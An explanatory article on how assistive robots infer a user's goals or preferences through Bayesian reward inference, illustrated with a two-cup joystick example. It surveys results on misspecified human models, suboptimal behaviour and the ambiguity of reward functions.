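# Inferring what a person wants in assistive robotics: errors from changing preferences and suboptimal behaviour, and whether empowerment avoids them

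## How an assistive robot infers what a person wants

Assistive robots help people with disabilities to eat, drink, wash and handle objects. To do more than obey each command, a robot has to work out what its user is trying to achieve, often only from what the user does. Researchers call this reward inference. The robot uses the person's behaviour or feedback to estimate a numerical score that represents what they want. The estimate relies on assumptions about how people act, and it fails when people act against their own aims or when their preferences change, sometimes because of the robot's help. One alternative, which its proponents call empowerment, is to increase the person's control over the future without estimating the score.

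Consider a person with limited arm movement who uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups, water on the left and tea on the right. Steering is slow because the joystick moves in two directions and the robot's hand in six (three for position, three for tilt), so the user has to keep switching between modes that control different movements. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a feeding study on a commercial assistive arm with three such modes. It cites interviews in which users of these arms said they mostly do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. A robot that knew which cup the person wanted could take over part of the steering. Roboticists call it shared autonomy when a person's commands and a robot's assistance together control one device.

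### State, action, reward and Q-value

The state is everything about the scene that matters for the task, here the positions of the hand and the two cups. An action is a choice of what to do next, such as pushing the joystick left. A reward function gives each state, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is for the person, and θ denotes the unknown part of this function. In the cup example, θ is either "water" or "tea", and the reward is high when the hand reaches the matching cup.

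Reward alone gives little guidance on which way to push, because it comes only when the hand arrives. The Q-value, written Q(s, a; θ), is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, usually with later rewards discounted. A push to the left has a high Q-value for someone who wants water and a low one for someone who wants tea.

Reward inference is called goal inference when the candidates for θ are a list of objects or places. It is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the evidence is demonstrated behaviour. IRL searches for the reward function behind the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Behaviour alone does not always determine the reward function.

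### One pass of the loop

The robot starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate goal. With nothing to go on, that is 0.5 for water and 0.5 for tea. Then the person pushes the joystick, and the robot computes how likely that push would be from someone who wanted water and from someone who wanted tea. For this it needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

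P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better actions are exponentially more likely, so mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. Early IRL work assumed optimal behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the "noisily expert" version to papers by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008.

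Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood of the push into a new belief:

P(θ | s, a) = P(a | s, θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all candidates θ′. Suppose that a push towards the wanted cup is worth 1 more in Q-value than a push away from it, and that β = 2. A person who wants water then pushes left with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. For a person who wants tea the two numbers swap. A push to the left is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely from the water drinker, and it multiplies the odds on water by 7.4.

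| Pushes towards water | Odds on water | Belief in water | Entropy of the belief (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.881 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.982 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

Entropy measures how undecided the belief is, with 1 bit for an even split between two goals and 0 for certainty. A mistaken push cancels exactly one correct push, so after left, left, right the belief is back at 0.881. The belief depends strongly on β. With β = 1, three left pushes raise it only to 0.953, and with β = 10 a single push, even one caused by tremor, multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

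The robot's confidence also depends on what counts as one push. Javdani and colleagues' controller ran 50 times a second, so a robot that counted every tick of a held joystick as a new push worth 1 would become certain almost immediately. In their system, while the hand is far from the targets, a command shifts the belief in proportion to the progress it makes towards each one. They also deliberately scored only the person's commands, not the resulting motion of the arm. If the robot moved the arm towards water because water already seemed more likely, and then counted that motion as evidence, it would become more confident in its existing guess.

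### From belief to assistance

The older way to act on the belief is to wait until one goal is probable enough, then help with it. Javdani and colleagues call this predict-then-act. In their feeding study, where participants steered a fork to one of three bites of food, this method helped only 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because its confidence measure in these experiments rose only as the hand neared a target. Their own method chooses the robot's action by its average cost over all goals, weighted by each goal's probability, so it can help before the goal is certain.

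The cups show why that is possible. Suppose reaching the water requires moving 10 cm/s forward and 4 cm/s left, and reaching the tea requires 10 forward and 4 right. If the robot gives each cup a probability of 0.5, the weighted average is 10 forward with no sideways movement, which helps in either case. After the person pushes once to the left, the average becomes 10 forward and about 3 left. Uncertainty about the goal is a reason not to help only where the goals require different movements.

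A common last step blends the two commands:

a = α · a_R + (1 − α) · a_H

Here a_H is the person's command, a_R the robot's, and α the robot's share of control. If the person drifts 2 cm/s to the left of the cup and the robot's command corrects 2 cm/s to the right, then α = 0.1 leaves a drift of 1.6 cm/s to the left, while α = 0.74 produces a drift of about 1 cm/s to the right. α therefore determines whose command prevails when the two conflict, and people notice. In a grasping study with ten participants, Javdani and colleagues' method was faster and needed less joystick input than a predict-then-act blend, yet the participants felt more in control with the blend. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own" when using Javdani and colleagues' method.

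### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person as a player in a game with the robot, rather than only as a source of evidence. In their model, human and robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a prior distribution over θ and learns more from what the human does. They named the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is now also called an assistance game, the term used in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020). Inferring a hidden goal from a list is the special case in which θ encodes one goal state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the belief from the two-cup loop is all the robot needs to remember from one step to the next.

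The game gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.51, a person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every θ equally likely then concludes only that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to this person. Had the person made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot could have inferred that the person values the two almost equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on the first two items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

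A person who teaches in this way is no longer a noisy optimiser of the task at hand, and a robot that uses the plain Boltzmann model may misread the lesson. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on the same class of games, makes the general point that the robot's new belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it has just observed. Making one of each, for example, is informative only because of what the person would have made under other values of θ.

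### From a list of goals to how gently

In the paperclip example, θ is a number on a scale rather than an item from a list of goals. Most preferences about care are of this kind. A person who wants to be fed also cares how hard the spoon presses and whether it spills. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) defines the person's reward as a task reward plus a preference reward. Here θ is the set of weights in the preference reward, with separate weights for contact force away from the mouth, excessive force (typically above 10 newtons) and spilled food.

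Two of the simulated users show how much the weights can differ. The first gives excessive force a weight of 5 and spillage a weight of 1, while the second gives them 0.005 and 10. A firm movement might incur one unit of excessive force and spill nothing, while a gentle one uses no excessive force but spills one unit of food. The first user scores the firm movement −5 and the gentle one −1, and the second scores them −0.005 and −10. Both movements deliver the food, but the first user prefers the gentle one and the second prefers the firm one.

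Bayes' rule still applies, but the belief becomes a density over all combinations of weights, and the sum in the denominator becomes an integral. That integral can rarely be solved by hand, so Qin and colleagues draw random samples of the weights instead. In simulated feeding, a robot that predicted the user's movements but did not infer weights earned a human reward of 118.2, and adding the inference raised it only to 118.7. The robot did meet the user's preferences better, with the penalty for excessive force falling from 4.6 to 0.3. A learning algorithm controlled the simulated users in all of these experiments, so they do not show whether real people's movements reveal that a spoon presses too hard clearly enough for a robot to learn from them.

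### The same loop in 2026

Large AI models have changed what surrounds the loop more than the loop itself. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a joystick-controlled arm for kitchen tasks such as opening an oven. A large language model looks at a description of the scene and proposes what the person might want next. The system collects proposals until it estimates a 95% chance that a further one would repeat an earlier one, and the number of times each goal came up sets its starting probability. From there on the method is familiar. Fu and colleagues call their Bayes update "functionally identical" to that of earlier shared-autonomy work, and score each command by

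P(a_H | s, θ) ∝ exp[β (cos(a_H, a_R) + 1)]

where the cosine is 1 if the person's command points the same way as the robot's command for goal θ, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The cosine stands in for the Q-value, and the "+ 1" multiplies every goal's score by the same factor, so it drops out. For two cups in opposite directions the cosines differ by 2, and β = 1 gives the factor of 7.4 from the worked example.

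The robot starts helping once its belief in a goal passes 0.8, and uses only α = 0.1 so that the person can always override it. It caps the probability of any goal at 0.95. In the example with two cups, the robot would start helping after the first push, and the second push would raise its belief to 0.95 instead of 0.982. One push the other way would then lower the belief to 0.72, and the robot would stop helping.

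Twelve people recruited on a campus tried the system, and eleven preferred it to plain joystick control and to two other assistive systems. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with plain joystick control, but people spent less time working the joystick, which may well matter most to a user who tires easily.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, replace the Q-value with a cost for pointing away from a goal or pushing with the wrong force. Fitting β to 1,968 recorded cursor movements gave a value of 10, which can't be compared with the 2 in the cup example because it multiplies a cost in different units. If a command points 29 degrees further from one goal than from another, the odds shift toward the second goal by a factor of about 33, before smoothing. On held-out movements, the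 model predicted the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. A learned policy uses the probabilities of all the goals to set the robot's share of control. In a cursor study with twelve participants, that share rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) adds the operator's gaze to the evidence and uses the entropy of the belief to set the level of autonomy. *Assistron* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to actions, where the others apply it to goals. It treats a pretrained robot policy as a prior over movements and the joystick command as a measurement of the intended movement. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that makes its guess obvious, because the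 user otherwise cannot see the robot's belief and does not know whether to keep steering or let go.

### What has to hold for the inference to work

The two-cup calculation is valid only under certain conditions, most of which designers state openly. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) lists several for the standard formulation: the robot knows how the world responds to actions, which goals are possible and how the user behaves given a goal, and the goal stays constant.

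Inferring intent correctly depends on having the right model of the user. Reddy and colleagues note that user input can be systematically suboptimal, in which case a model that treats errors as random does not recover the intent. Even competent users depart from the model. Javdani and colleagues assumed that people act as if the robot were not helping, but found that some participants let the arm do most of the task and gave only small corrections. The 23 participants in the feeding study were able-bodied, and Farhadi and colleagues screened theirs for neurological disease that could affect movement, so a β that fits these users may be badly wrong for someone with a tremor.

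The robot can infer the right goal only if that goal is among its candidates. The probabilities it assigns to the candidates add up to 1, so if the only candidates are a cup of tea and one other cup, and a person reaches for a sugar bowl just beyond the tea, the robot will infer that they want tea. Fu and colleagues guard against missing goals by having the robot withhold help when a command points away from every candidate. This safeguard doesn't catch the sugar bowl error, because the bowl lies in the same direction as the tea.

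θ has to stay fixed. Javdani and colleagues assume a goal that does not change during the task, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, had twelve participants alternate between objects on a desk, on cue, in the middle of a reach. Under those conditions standard shared autonomy left the person's and the robot's commands further apart than they were with no assistance at all.

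The inference also assumes that the robot does not alter θ, what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues assume that users do not change their goal because of the assistance, though they cite work by Nikolaidis and colleagues that models users who do. Suppose a person wants water, but the arm starts moving towards the tea, and the person decides that tea will do and pushes the arm along. The Bayes update counts that push as evidence that they wanted tea from the start.

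## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

In the two-cup example, the robot had only two candidate goals and a human model that matched the person. In practice there are far more candidates, and the human model is at best roughly right. When there are many candidates, several reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour, even if the human model is correct. If the model is wrong, the robot can also become confident in the wrong reward function. Watching the person for longer in the same setting solves neither problem.

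### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect how a person ranks their options. Under the Boltzmann model, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the Q-value, so a person with β = 2 who gains 1 from a correct push acts just like a person with β = 1 who gains 2.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two other changes to a reward function that leave behaviour untouched. In potential shaping, every state s gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by

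γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the discount factor γ is the present value of a reward of 1 that comes one step later. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 for one position beside the tea and 0 everywhere else. Moving the hand to that position earns a bonus of 9. Leaving it on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 at the moment of entry. The two cancel, so a person with this odd reward function steers exactly like someone who cares only about the water.

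The other change, S′-redistribution, concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a fast movement spills the water half the time. One person scores the movement 1 either way, while another scores it 2 when nothing spills and 0 when the water spills. Both expect an average score of 1 from the movement, so this difference does not change how they act.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Given enough data, a robot with the correct Boltzmann model therefore learns a reward function that ranks every policy as the person would.

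That guarantee covers only the setting in which the robot observed the person. Suppose a slow movement is worth 1.5 to both people, so both choose it over the fast one. The robot then takes over and, being steadier, spills only one time in ten. The fast movement is still worth 1 to the first person, but it is now worth 1.8 to the second, who would prefer it. The robot could not have learned this difference from their earlier choices. An assistive robot often changes the dynamics (the way the world responds to actions) by helping, and Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard human models can guarantee correct transfer to new dynamics or to a new discount factor.

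### Every explanation needs a planner as well as a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot that does not know how the person's reward produces their actions. The planner is their term for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the robot already knows π perfectly and can predict every action, so that a shortage of data cannot be the reason it fails to infer the reward.

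Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs the observed policy. The table lists five explanations for why a person steers to the water.

| Planner | Reward function | The person, on this account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best action | R: water good, tea bad | Wants water and steers to it |
| Picks the worst action | −R: water bad, tea good | Wants tea and always defeats their own aim |
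| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and steers by reflex |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Wanted every single push, slips included |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Dislikes every push and makes it anyway |

The second row has a counterpart in the Boltzmann model. A person who wants tea and has β = −2 pushes left, towards the water, with probability 0.88, the same probability as a person who wants water and has β = 2. If the robot thinks β = 2 and β = −2 are equally likely, its belief in water stays at 0.5 however many left pushes it sees. If it gives β = −2 a probability of 1%, its belief in water rises towards 0.99 but never exceeds it, because the prior alone sets that limit.

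When several explanations fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows of the table come close to that minimum, because each needs only the program for the policy and a short addition such as "ignore the reward".

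A pair that people would find reasonable probably needs a longer program, because it has to separate what the person wanted from bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes only the prices, but a reasonable pair must also specify how much of each price was due to the digits, and people disagree about such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable pairs need longer programs, and they acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. The sign-flipped pair in the second row does not rely on this conjecture, because it adds only two minus signs to the correct explanation and is therefore about equally simple in any sensible language.

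Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. The robot cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour under some planner.

To choose between the pairs, the robot needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observation alone, such as the assumption that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

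They illustrate a further source of evidence, the procedure in a person's head, with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Inspecting the procedure would distinguish them, but only if the observer knew which of its internal quantities stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

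The argument also applies to asking the person, because an answer is behaviour too. "I want water" is evidence that the person wants water only if people tend to say what they want. That assumption is safe for most users, as is a positive β. Designers have less evidence for assumptions about how far ahead a user plans or how well the user understands the controls.

### How wrong the human model can be

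Every practical model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular deviation if a robot using it is still guaranteed to learn a reward function equivalent to the true one when the person deviates from the model in that way. They count two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

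| Human model | Tolerated deviations, same best policies | Tolerated deviations, same full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann | Any in which the best actions stay the most likely in every state and no action has zero probability | A wrong β, nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person seeks reward but also keeps actions random) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness, nothing else |
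| Optimal behaviour | None | None |

The Boltzmann model can still meet the weaker standard when the user makes many mistakes. A user who pushes the right way 60% of the time instead of 88% causes no lasting error. The guarantee fails if the user's most frequent push is wrong in even one state.

Skalse and Abate analyse what a robot learns from unlimited data, where a wrong β only rescales the reward. A robot that has seen only three pushes can still be far too confident if β is wrong, so their result is consistent with the two-cup example, where the belief depended strongly on β.

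None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics by either standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) undermined Skalse and Abate's 2023 supposition that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar ranking of policies. It replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. To calculate this distance, they remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution from both functions, scale them to the same size and halve the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that expresses some preference is 0.5 away from one that values all policies equally.

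On this scale, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot assumes γ = 0.95 when the person's true value is 0.9, and let Φ be 1,000 beside the tea. The bonus for moving there is 950 and the penalty for leaving is 1,000. At γ = 0.95 the penalty is worth 950 on entry and cancels the bonus, so the robot cannot rule out a reward function that contains both. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is worth only 900 on entry, which leaves a net gain of 50. If the water is worth 1, the detour past the tea is worth fifty times as much as the drink. A smaller error in γ would do the same harm with a larger Φ. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for errors in the assumed dynamics, and note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

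They also prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking almost completely. With β = 2 and a Q-value difference of 0.01 in favour of water, a person pushes left 50.5% of the time. If the difference favours tea instead, they push left 49.5% of the time. Confusing the two does little harm if the person barely cares which drink they get. But β = 0.02 and a difference of 1 also give 50.5%, and in that case the person cares a great deal but has very poor control of the joystick.

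These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee even if the model works well for most others. Skalse and Abate point out that a narrower set of candidate reward functions may exclude the bad pairs. In their 2023 paper, they give the example of a set where each candidate rewards only one transition, such as the final movement onto a cup. The discount factor then does not affect which policy is best.

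### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a worst case. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is 0 when the two assign the same probabilities to actions. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible value.

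In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case numbers in a tiny window get a billion times their normal weight. If the window is near the top of the range, a robot that sees one choice from inside it infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0. But if the window is 10⁻¹² wide, a person with θ below 0.001 picks a number inside it only about 6 times in 10,000. The example requires a bias at exactly the action in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

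Their main result is an upper bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the error in the human model halves this bound.

The bound assumes that one value of θ fits the data best and that both the person's policy and the model are strongly log-concave in θ. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can therefore never become more likely again at higher θ. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple case that violates this condition, a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is best for θ from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 but not in between.

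They show that when the discount factor is wrong, D is at most proportional to the size of the error, but the constant of proportionality is large. In their gridworld (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), an error of 0.01 in the discount factor gives a limit of 500 on D. The inferred θ in that experiment could only lie between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9. The formula gives no useful limit in cases like this, so evidence that such errors do little harm in practice has to come from the experiments.

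In the gridworld, simulated people headed for a goal worth 3 or settled for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and every move had a 30% chance of going astray. Hong and colleagues made these people misjudge that chance or gave them a discount factor that was too low. On all three maps, small errors in the human model accompanied small errors in the inferred value of the goal. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the robot inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observations of a player who misjudged the engines or was still learning.

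Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. As they shifted the robot's human model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of a small model error causing a large mistake. The test is fairly easy, since it pools ten people into one policy and the robot has to infer only a single number.

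That single number is also the main reason these results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's. The detour example needed a reward function with a huge bonus beside the tea and a huge penalty for leaving. No position of a landing pad produces such a function, so the inference excludes the harmful candidates from the start. Hong and colleagues assume that one θ fits best, which rules out the kind of ambiguity that the discount-factor theorem depends on. Their bound also averages over the data a person might produce, while Skalse and Abate require success for every reward function.

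The two groups also disagree about what counts as a small error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the water differ by only 0.0004 in squared distance, yet they rank water and tea in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one. Skalse and Abate also object that a unique best θ is rare in real problems and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues partly agree, warning that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without noticing.

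A robot that chooses from a short list of cups, including the right one, is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments and much less vulnerable to Skalse and Abate's worst cases than a robot that fits a flexible reward function to everything its user does.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Another response to the ambiguity is to stop asking for a single answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, return a feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions compatible with the demonstrations. They drop the Boltzmann model and ask instead for an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

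(best achievable value under r) − (value of the demonstrator's behaviour under r) ≤ ε

Suppose reaching the water is worth w and reaching the tea is worth 1 − w. One person reaches the water 80% of the time and the tea otherwise, and the designer allows their average reward to fall short of the best possible by at most ε = 0.2. If w = 1, the person averages 0.8 out of a possible 1, which is just within the limit. If w = 0.3, they average 0.38 out of a possible 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.32 rules this value out. Any w from 0.375 to 1 is consistent with the person's behaviour. Adding a second person who wants the same thing, reaches the water 95% of the time and has ε = 0.05 narrows the range to between 0.474 and 1.

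Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible reward functions but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can still be enough if, together, they are competent at every part of the task. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They scored each inferred reward function by how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum achievable under that function, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043. The score of a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward function to the pooled data, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

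The set always includes w = 0.5, where the person doesn't care which cup they get, because no behaviour is a mistake for someone who is indifferent. The robot still has to pick one value from the set before it can act. Kim and colleagues choose the value under which the demonstrators do best compared with a policy known to be poor, such as random action. In the cup example, that gives w = 1.

The limits on suboptimality are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They exclude a person who wants only tea but keeps steering to the water, because that person would fall short by 0.8. If the designer sets a limit too low, the method can exclude the correct value of w. For example, setting ε = 0.1 for the first person excludes every w above 0.75, including the correct value of 1. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, and leave a more principled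 way of choosing them to future work.

They also assume that all demonstrators share the same reward function. A feeding robot with one user would have to treat each meal as a separate demonstrator, with a looser limit for days when the person's control is poor. The assumption would then hold only if the person wanted the same things at every meal.

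## How each kind of suboptimal behaviour misleads the robot

A wrong model of the person may delay the robot by only a few joystick pushes, or it may leave the robot certain of the wrong goal, depending on how the person's behaviour differs from the model. In the two-cup example, with β = 2, the robot expects 12% of pushes to be random mistakes. Real users may make mistakes more often, find one direction harder than the other, or misunderstand the controls. They may also plan only one step ahead, avoid risks, or exaggerate a movement to make their goal clearer to the robot.

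### Random slips

Suppose a user with a tremor wants the water on the left but pushes the wrong way 35% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, that error rate corresponds to β = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62. If the first three pushes all go right, a robot that assumes β = 2 gives the tea on the right a probability of 0.998, while a robot with the correct β gives it 0.86. The first robot is too confident because it assumes that three wrong pushes in a row happen once in 590 attempts, when for this user they happen about once in 23.

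The error fades with more pushes, because each push adds an average of 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.6 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the person wants water. But the robot may act before the error is corrected. With β = 2 and the threshold of 0.8 that Fu and colleagues used, it sets off towards the wrong cup after the first push 35% of the time. With β = 0.62, it waits until it has seen three more pushes in one direction than in the other. It then picks the wrong cup only 14% of the time, but takes about seven pushes on average to decide.

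Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) fitted β separately for each kind of feedback. They gave the person a known reward function, recorded the feedback, and chose the β that made it most likely. In the cup example, the robot would ask the user to steer to the water, and would count the wrong pushes. Seven wrong pushes out of 20 give β = ln(13 / 7) ≈ 0.62. With so few pushes, this estimate is rough, because the same user could easily have made five wrong pushes, which would give 1.10, or nine, which would give 0.20.

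Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grids where the colour of each cell determined its reward. After twenty pieces of calibration feedback, the robot did about as well as one that knew the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, the calibrated robot did much better than one that assumed β = 1.

They also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations of their choices at any β, so a low value only makes the robot less confident. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

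In a user study, seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. In each comparison, they chose the better of two paths. The researchers made the controls slippery, so demonstrating was harder than comparing. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

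In the cup example, one push by the user with the tremor removes an average of 0.07 bits of the robot's uncertainty, starting from an even belief. If the same user answers the question "Water or tea?" correctly 95% of the time, one answer removes an average of 0.71 bits. A robot that uses the same β for pushes and answers has no reason to prefer the question. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when β really is the same for both, provided it is low. A noisy demonstrator picks from a large set of movements, many of which reveal little, whereas the robot can choose the two options in a comparison so that either answer is useful.

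### Limited ability

A lower β does not correct mistakes that mostly go in one direction. Suppose another user also wants the water, but has so much difficulty pushing left that 60% of their pushes go right. With β = 2, each push adds an average of 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 to the log-odds of tea, so the robot becomes more certain of the wrong cup as it observes more pushes. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for the Boltzmann model excludes this case.

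Calibrating β does not reveal the problem either. Suppose this user pushes right 90% of the time when they want tea. Their error rate is then 60% when they want water and 10% when they want tea, or 35% on average, and the fitted β is 0.62, the same as for the user with the tremor. A robot that recorded the pushes for each cup separately would learn that a left push is four times as likely when the user wants water (0.4 against 0.1), while a right push is only 1.5 times as likely when they want tea (0.9 against 0.6). The table shows what three robots infer from 20 pushes, eight to the left and twelve to the right.

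| Robot's model of this user | Average change in log-odds on water per push | Belief in water after 20 pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | −0.40 | 0.0003 |
| Boltzmann, fitted β = 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Separate push rates for each cup | +0.31 | 0.998 |

Recording separate rates is practical for two cups, but not for a task with thousands of possible movements. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe limited ability by means of the choice set Ξ, which contains all the movements a person is capable of showing the robot. The Boltzmann model then gives a whole movement ξ the probability

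P(ξ | θ, Ξ) = exp(β r(ξ; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′; θ))

where r is the reward for the movement and the sum runs over every ξ′ in Ξ. The robot has to guess this set, and standard IRL assumes that it contains every movement the robot could make.

The main example is a user who wants the arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. Suppose the robot considers movements that spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, and two reward functions, one that subtracts the fraction spilled and one that adds it. With β = 5, a single demonstration that spills 75% makes the robot 92% sure that the user wants to spill coffee, because most of the alternatives would have spilled less. If the robot knew that the user could only spill 75% or everything, the same demonstration would make it 78% sure that they want to keep the coffee in the cup. After three such demonstrations, the robot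 would be 98% sure of the right answer if it knew the user's limits, and 99.9% sure of the wrong one if it didn't.

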